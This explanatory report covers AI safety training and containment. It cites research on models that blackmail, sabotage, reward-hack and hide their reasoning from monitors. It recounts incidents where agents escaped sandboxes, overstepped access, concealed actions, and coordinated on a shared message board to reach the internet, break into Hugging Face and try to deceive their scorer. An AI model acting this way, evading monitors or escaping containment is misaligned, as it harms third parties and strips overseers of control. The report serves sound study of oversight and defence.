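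Several gatekeepers are safer than one if they judge separately. If each of three people wrongly approves one dangerous request in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one in 1,000. If they read the same misleading explanation, or each assumes that the others have checked, the rate could be close to one in ten. Gatekeepers also need a way to act on what they notice. During OpenAI's incidents in 2026, some early warnings never reached the right staff.

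All this assumes that the gatekeeper understands the request. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can read a command and see what it would delete. Anthropic did not expect the same of the office workers who use Claude Cowork, so it put that agent's code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and let users choose which folders it could reach. They can make that choice once, without understanding the commands the agent runs later.

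## Do restrictions built into the model itself hold?

Developers also build restrictions into the model, so that it won't propose a dangerous command that a tired reviewer might approve. These restrictions apply wherever the model runs, even when a sandbox has a hole or a user turns approvals off. They tend to work on cases like those in training and are less dependable on other cases.

Developers have three main methods:

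- Refusal training gives the model many examples of good responses to bad requests or tempting situations. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make such responses more likely. The model should then decline a forbidden act even when it has the access and skill to carry it out.
- Penalties are part of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring conduct more common. Taking points off for unwanted conduct should make it rare.
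- Knowledge removal keeps dangerous material out of the training data. It should work even if somebody gets past the model's refusals, because the model would lack the necessary skill.

Ball and colleagues' theorem makes these methods more important, since it concerns only filters outside the model.

### What a model learns from refusing

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

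The researchers first generated many similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained the model on them. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed the right behaviour in nearly the same situation. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

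But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had received this kind of training and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests. In unfamiliar situations, though, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received the training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can remove the symptom developers were using to detect a wider problem.

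A much smaller set of conversations worked better. In each, a user asked the assistant for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The assistant faced no dilemma itself and took no action. Training on three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word) worked as well on the original scenarios as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in the audit.

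In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so the choice of topic doesn't explain the success. Including reasons wasn't enough either, since the 85-million-token set also had them and did worse in the audit. The best results came from careful reasoning applied to situations unlike the test.

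### Why prohibitions leave gaps

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original blackmail problem to a gap in the safety training. For Claude 4, nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on patterns from its earlier training text, including science fiction about disloyal machines. In one scenario, the model misbehaved much more often when it had a name other than Claude.

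Two remedies support this explanation. Adding tool descriptions to the existing safety exercises substantially reduced misconduct, even though the tools were useless for the requests. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) found a similar gap. They taught a model about reward hacking (scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend), then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding exercises. The model learned to hack the exercises, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempted sabotage in Claude Code. After safety training in ordinary chats, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

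One reason for such gaps is that any set of examples fits many rules. Suppose a developer trains the coding agent to refuse requests to delete files it shouldn't touch. The agent might learn to protect people's work, or it might only learn to avoid the delete command. Both rules fit the training examples, but if the disk is full and the agent could make room by overwriting somebody's file, only the first rule would stop it.

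Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models can learn different values from identical training examples. Before the usual alignment training, the models read different documents about the values that the training was meant to teach, and the values they learned depended on which documents they had read.

A prohibition is less likely to hold in a more capable agent because the agent finds more ways to reach its goal. If each new way has an independent 1% chance of falling outside what the agent learned to avoid, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 does. An agent under pressure to finish the task may well choose that one, since it has learned to avoid the others.

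Harm can also be spread over several steps, none of which closely resembles a forbidden act. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.5 on the simulated laptop of a founder who was closing a company and had moved $35,000 of its money to a personal account. In one run, the model sent 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the transfer, and removed the transfer from the company's records. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the transfer. In another run, it recognized the problem at the start and refused to send the figure. The model could identify the fraud, but it did so reliably only when the request looked like an obvious forgery.

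### Penalties and hidden shortcuts

A penalty depends on a grader noticing the unwanted conduct. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple case, let *g* be the extra reward the agent can expect from breaking the rule, *d* the chance of detection and *c* the penalty. Breaking the rule pays on average whenever

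*g* > *d* × *c*.

Suppose a violation gives the agent a reward of *g* = 1, and being caught carries a penalty of *c* = 10. If the monitor catches *d* = 20% of violations, the agent loses 1 per violation on average. If the agent learns to evade the monitor and *d* falls to 5%, it gains 0.5 on average. Further training then rewards violations, so it can make the agent less safe. With a larger penalty or a better monitor, the agent must evade detection more often before violations have a positive average reward, but it still gains from finding the cases that the monitor misses.

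Baum also argues that an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks may learn to obey safety rules only during alignment training. There is some evidence that a model's behavior depends on how much scrutiny it expects. *why do models task game*, a 2026 study on the Alignment Forum, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

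In one Google training run, a penalty changed what a model wrote more than what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Meanwhile, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

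If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Openly discussed hacks would fall from 89 to 80, so someone who relied on the reasoning to detect hacks would see a slight improvement even though the total had risen.

In a comparable run whose grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. So the penalty probably caused the model's silence about hacks, but this comparison doesn't show whether it also caused the extra hacking. The run was small and was not used for any production model, so these figures don't measure how Gemini 4 Argon itself behaves.

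Google's result fits an earlier one from OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), in which one model read the written reasoning of another, o3-mini, to catch reward hacking. This worked far better than monitoring only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model. Adding the monitor's judgement to the training reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents under light training pressure, but under greater pressure models learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning, as Zvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* explains. Dragan and Popa likewise give the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

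A model's written reasoning may not stay informative even if developers leave it alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always erode good conduct, however. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the gains from earlier alignment training survived reinforcement learning, and misconduct continued to fall. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour came from its initial training combined with training on examples, not from reinforcement learning. Baum's inequality identifies conduct that would be advantageous, but that conduct may never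 arise in a real training run. Researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have begun to measure which training pressures make bad traits more common. They hope to change those pressures directly, according to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Knowledge removal matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training.

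Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with both included.

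The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The agent received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

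Without the removal, the additional training would therefore have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal prevented 9.5 of those points, or about one-sixth. The rest of the increase came with training that Moonshot wanted to keep. This is unsurprising, since repairing a flaw takes much of the same understanding as exploiting it.

Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models could do, not to make the model harmless. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the test. The removal brought K3.1 Pro below that score, which met Moonshot's aim, but the released model can still carry out most of the attacks in the test.

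The comparison concerns material removed late in development. Filtering from the beginning might achieve more, particularly for specialized facts that few other subjects depend on. Even then, an agent with internet access could look up some of what its developers left out.

### How far good training carries over

Some targeted training carries over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked on one failure at a time and tried each method with about half an hour of training on a single processor.

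The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark not used during development, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

These results show that a model can learn more than the exact cases it has seen. But even the held-back tests covered kinds of failure, such as deception, that already had names and several public benchmarks. Training against known failures is worthwhile, but it gives less assurance about a capable agent, which may do harm in a way for which nobody has built a benchmark.

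Teaching a model values doesn't reliably work either. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' success, because they tried many versions of their training data on older models, and the best versions worked far better than others that looked similar. Developers can't yet assume that a given set of training data will generalize, though they can find some that does.

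### Forbidding an act and changing an aim

A prohibition limits how an agent may pursue its goal, while changing the agent's aims alters the goal itself or what else the agent cares about while pursuing it. If the coding agent wants only to finish the repair, a rule against deleting files is an obstacle it can get around by overwriting a file. If it also wants to preserve the programmer's work, it has a reason not to overwrite the file, even though no rule forbids it. In Baum's terms, the second agent treats the rule as evidence of what people intended.

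An agent can know a rule and still break it. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. The agent recognized in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing, then broke the rule and hid this from the user. In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents also noted that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

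Anthropic has moved some way from prohibitions towards aims. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Claude's earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the newer one relies more on judgement about the situation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that the model may not always live up to it.

The two approaches overlap because both change the same weights. A model trained to refuse may come to care about the people the refusals protect, and one trained on texts about good values may learn only to talk about them. Hubinger and co-workers found that the effect of training also depends on how an act is presented. When they told the model that reward hacking was acceptable in the exercises, it still learned to hack, but the hacking led to much less misconduct elsewhere. The model hacked whether or not it was told this, so the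 difference probably lay in what it had learned about itself or its task.

Outside observers can't easily tell whether a model has adopted a new aim or only a habit of obeying, because both produce the same behaviour in familiar cases. Testing the model in unfamiliar cases helps, as does changing whether it believes anyone is watching.

An agent with strong values of its own may also override its operators. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment because it would take away a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader had overruled the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Many other models also interfered, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs, but they almost always told the team.

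Lynch and colleagues had searched for a scenario that would produce such behaviour, and in 12 of its runs Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, the agents were acting on an apparent moral concern, and a better-intentioned agent with the same concern might do the same. Claude's constitution therefore includes prohibitions as well as values, such as a rule against secretly sabotaging work the model's operators assign. Such a rule lets people correct a model whose values turn out to be wrong, provided the model follows the rule even when it is confident that its values are right.

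## What did containment failures before mid-2026 show?

A program can get past a barrier without values, plans or any wish to escape. Some of the clearest examples come from evolutionary computing, in which a computer makes random changes to a population of candidate designs, scores each one and breeds the next generation from the best. The process has no foresight and keeps any design that scores well, even if it does so for a reason nobody anticipated.

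### Blind search

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, from ten transistors. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. For any circuit whose output exceeded 60 cycles per second, the score was

*a* + *k* · (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) · (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|),

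where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub> the lowest and highest frequencies during a two-millisecond sample, and *k* a constant. A strong, steady signal at the target frequency therefore scored best.

Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring formula does not distinguish between a signal that a circuit generates and one that it receives.

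Nobody had blocked this radio link because nobody knew it existed. Other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was plugged in, and some stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Like the processor flaws behind Meltdown and Spectre, these circuits depended on physical effects that the usual model of the hardware leaves out.

A simulation would have ruled out the radio because, as Bird and Layzell point out, its programmer decides in advance which outside influences exist. But simulations and scoring programs have gaps too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary experiments with surprising results. In one, a system evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored them against files of correct answers. One candidate deleted those files, and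 the scoring program then gave every candidate full marks. In another, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could only push a box around. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open, so the arm could pick the box up. The researchers had stunted the robot, in Bostrom's terms, but had removed only its usual way of grasping.

The collection also includes a safety test that stopped working. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random mutations, and wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed flat for a while and then rose, because the test always supplied the same inputs and some mutants stopped copying whenever they received them. Those mutants passed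 the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

Ofria made the test's inputs vary as they did in the main environment. This helped, but some organisms then performed, only part of the time, the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem only by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Good behaviour in a test can therefore be a response to the test itself, even in a program with no concept of being tested.

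These stories can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. Most of the researchers eventually closed the gaps. They were able to because a failed run did little harm, which let them fix one fault, run the search again and check for others.

### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to gauge the size of the Internet, but it infected about 10% of the Internet within 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out*. It spread partly by guessing weak passwords and exploiting a flaw in a common email program.

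Morris had built in a limit by making the worm check each new machine for an existing copy and usually move on if the machine reported one. An administrator could have kept the worm out by making a clean machine falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm install itself anyway in one out of seven such cases. The security company Exabeam explains that this ratio did too little to slow the worm's reproduction.

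To see why, suppose, as a simplification, that every machine within reach already has the worm and each copy tries one machine per round. Every answer is then yes, but one in seven still produces a new copy, so the number of copies grows by a seventh each round. It doubles in just over five rounds and is almost 800 times larger after 50. With a ratio of one in 70, the same growth would still have happened, but it would have taken about nine times as long.

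The limit failed because Morris had weakened it to protect the program's purpose, and because it restricted the rate of copying rather than the total number of copies. It was also part of the program it was meant to restrain, so every new copy carried the same mistake. An operator whose agents can start other agents faces a similar choice, and a fixed cap on the number of agents, enforced from outside, is safer than a low rate written into each agent.

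### Leaks from high-containment laboratories

A barrier that was sound when it was built can fail years later because nobody has maintained it. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens rely on sealed cabinets, controlled rooms, waste treatment and strict procedures. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle, pigs and sheep, escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, attribute the leak to old, damaged drainage pipes. Contaminated wastewater seeped out of them, and the virus reached nearby farms.

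The review attributes ten of its 16 escapes to procedural errors and only one, Pirbright, to an engineering cause. The other five had no stated cause. The largest escape began at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. Staff had used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that normally comes from livestock. In 2014, people moving laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox virus in a cold store. The vials were no longer in the institution's records.

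Blacksell and colleagues also counted 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and attributed 69.3% to procedural errors. That share is high largely because of one bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which caused 154 of the infections, including 109 in a single outbreak across teaching and clinical laboratories. Of those 154, 150 were attributed to procedural errors. Among the other 155 infections, procedural errors caused about 41%, and needle injuries, spills and similar accidents caused roughly another third, so handling mishaps still explain most of them.

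The true number of laboratory accidents is unknown. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report them. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to 2024 and found 712 infections, but warns that most causes are unknown or under-reported. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these counts without knowing how much work the laboratories did.

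The comparison with AI holds for operators, who also forget what they have stored, skip steps and put off repairs. It doesn't hold for what is being contained, because a virus doesn't look for the damaged pipe. Repairing nine of ten equally leaky pipes stops about nine-tenths of the leak, but closing nine of ten gaps in a sandbox may achieve almost nothing against an agent that tries them all.

### Why prisons usually hold

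Prisons seem to show that clever captives don't always escape. Prisoners are about as intelligent as their guards and often outnumber them, yet most stay inside until their release.

Prisons rely heavily on walls and locks, which prisoners can't open by persuasion. Guards also know what prisoners are able to do. A prisoner has one body and moves at human speed, so guards can count heads and soon notice that somebody is missing. Anyone who escapes needs food, shelter and money while the police search for them. Most sentences end eventually, and an escape attempt can lengthen them, so many prisoners are better off waiting. Prison builders have also learned from centuries of escapes, and the first prisons presumably held people less well.

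Several of these advantages carry over to AI. A disconnected cable works like a wall, and software can do much of the guarding. Unlike prison governors, operators can also pause an agent, restore it to an earlier state, or give hundreds of copies a staged chance to escape.

Prisons have other advantages that don't carry over to containing agents. An agent that reaches the open internet might copy itself, and then catching one copy wouldn't end the escape. Its abilities may change with every new version, so experience with one version may not apply to the next. A prison can also manage without its inmates' work, whereas an agent's owners want its output every day.

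Even good prisons are better at confining inmates than at stopping their messages. Inmates smuggle in phones and direct crimes outside, sometimes with help from corrupt staff. An agent acts almost entirely by sending messages to people and other machines, so containing it resembles stopping inmates' messages, which prisons do badly.

### OpenAI's o1 test

Language models began finding gaps in their test environments while their hacking skills were still modest. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes a hacking exercise for an early version of o1-preview, a model trained to reason before it answers. The model had to break into a deliberately flawed program on another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a bug had kept that machine from starting. While looking for the machine, the model found that a misconfiguration had exposed the software that managed the test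 machines. It used that access to get the text without breaking into the program.

This path was open, and finding it did not take expert skill. OpenAI rated the released model about as capable as the early version. With 12 attempts at each of a set of similar challenges, the released model solved 43% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 7.3% of those at professional level.

The incident was also less serious than an escape. OpenAI had not relied on the exposed layer for security, and the model did not get past the infrastructure around it. The company called the behaviour benign and typical of the troubleshooting it expects models to do, but saw elements of power seeking because the model responded to an impossible task by acquiring more access. The early version lacked the released model's additional safety training, though the incident doesn't show whether that training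 would have changed its behaviour. The model had been told to get the text and had no reason, within the test, to treat the other route as forbidden.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A model defeated a working barrier in early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was meant to allow access to only a few approved services. The model developed a way past this restriction, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

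Because the user had asked for the escape, the test is evidence that the model could escape but provides little evidence about whether it would try unprompted. The unrequested posts are more worrying because they could have helped other people defeat similar barriers. The sandbox was separate from the systems that held the model's weights, and the model showed no ability to reach those or any other internal systems.

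Outside testers found that an early version of the model could escape from sandboxes with known flaws or configuration errors, but in a harder test it found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date. That result supports careful maintenance, as Pirbright does. But it covers only the effort the testers allowed, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit.

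Other incidents happened during ordinary work at Anthropic. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down all users' similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. It also published internal technical material that a user had meant to keep private. In both cases, the model misused access it had been given. In several other cases, early versions of the model obtained passwords and other credentials that staff had deliberately withheld.

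A few early versions tried to hide what they had done. One found the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its own answer should not look too accurate. Such concealment occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. The company is fairly confident that the models were trying to finish their assigned tasks and had no hidden goal.

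Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice's because the guide takes them on harder climbs. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but staff give it four times as much unsupervised work, the expected number of incidents doubles, and the model's greater skill can make each one worse.

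Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use, but it still did not know how risky the early versions were. Its automated audits could not easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour occurred. Ofria's test similarly differed from the environment that mattered.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gathered cases like these for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scored each for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Twenty-five involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

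No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that had successfully erased its traces would probably never have entered METR's catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

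The catalogue can't be used to rank the companies either, because a developer that publishes more of its failures will look worse. Twenty-one incidents came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 involving Mythos Preview, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Another 18 came from METR's own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting. Two came from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misconduct, which makes the list more relevant to ordinary use, although many of the cases arose in evaluations.

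Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Progress Report* (2026). METR reported that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The report's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Containment therefore depended partly on the companies' ability to investigate and respond.

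Detection has to come first, and METR found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Models at the time needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher had.

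METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible in the coming months. OpenAI's agents began breaking out of a test environment on July 9, less than two months after the report appeared, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

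## What happened when OpenAI's agents left their test environments?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and then into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI discovered this on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

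Two accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

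### One service shared by separate sandboxes

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent is told about a flaw in a program and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the exercises without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with reduced safeguards.

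OpenAI isolated each agent in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But the agents sometimes needed software packages, so their sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory had an internet connection for downloading packages, and many sandboxes used the same copy of it with the same password. It therefore linked the agents to one another and, indirectly, to the outside world. In Lampson's terms, it was a storage channel, because one agent could write data there for another to read.

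### From a stray note to an outage

The trouble began during training, when agents were given tasks they could not complete. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files from the internet, but it had no internet access. It tried to get the files through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind. On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began writing their own.

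Agents could write these notes using the shared password, so they did not have to break in. By May 26, however, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. A month later they had administrator control of the service.

OpenAI's staff saw some of this as it happened. Around late May, an internal team noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic crashed Artifactory on July 4.

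The crash led to a proper investigation, and OpenAI found the takeover. It rebuilt the service, removed the shared password from new work, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild also wiped the message board, though the people leading the response did not realize the board existed or why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

This repair was too narrow. Agents in separate sandboxes still shared a service that could fetch things from the internet. The research model had also been in training while it could use the board and the internet connection, and wiping the messages did not remove whatever it had learned from doing so.

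### The attack on Hugging Face

Within a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet. Late on July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag. It had found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base with easier internet access. Modal's own platform stayed secure. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

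Early on July 11, the agents extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By the end, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, taken full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a limited amount of private data. They had also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system.

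The attack faded on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

The incident combined all the main types of containment failure. The agents misused permitted access when they wrote the early notes, since OpenAI had supplied the password. The exposed credentials were an open path. The agents broke out when they reached the internet and when they entered Hugging Face's servers, because they defeated working barriers by finding previously unknown flaws.

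A few months earlier, outside testers had reported that Claude Mythos Preview could not find a new way out of a well-maintained sandbox. OpenAI had also tested its sandbox, but its agents found several unknown flaws in Artifactory and combined them. The difference may reflect effort as much as skill, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and those on the board could build on one another's discoveries.

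### Detection

From July 13, agents turned to OpenAI's own research systems. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Some of these agents ran on a different research model and used keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory.

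Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21 and said the incident had not affected its customers' data.

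The July 19 alert came 68 days after the note about the protein file and eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face. It came only because agents had also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, since its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how ExploitGym would score them.

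Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that a scorer would also read the record of each run and reject any flag the agent had not obtained through the named flaw. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned". They looked for ways to deceive this scorer, and hoped data stored at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

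OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and received full marks, so nothing they found at Hugging Face could have improved their scores.

To study the motives more closely, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments and had others recruit agents near the end of their computing budgets for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks.

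These motives are much narrower than a wish for freedom or power. That is only somewhat reassuring, since a mistaken belief about a marking scheme was enough to cause an attack on a real company.

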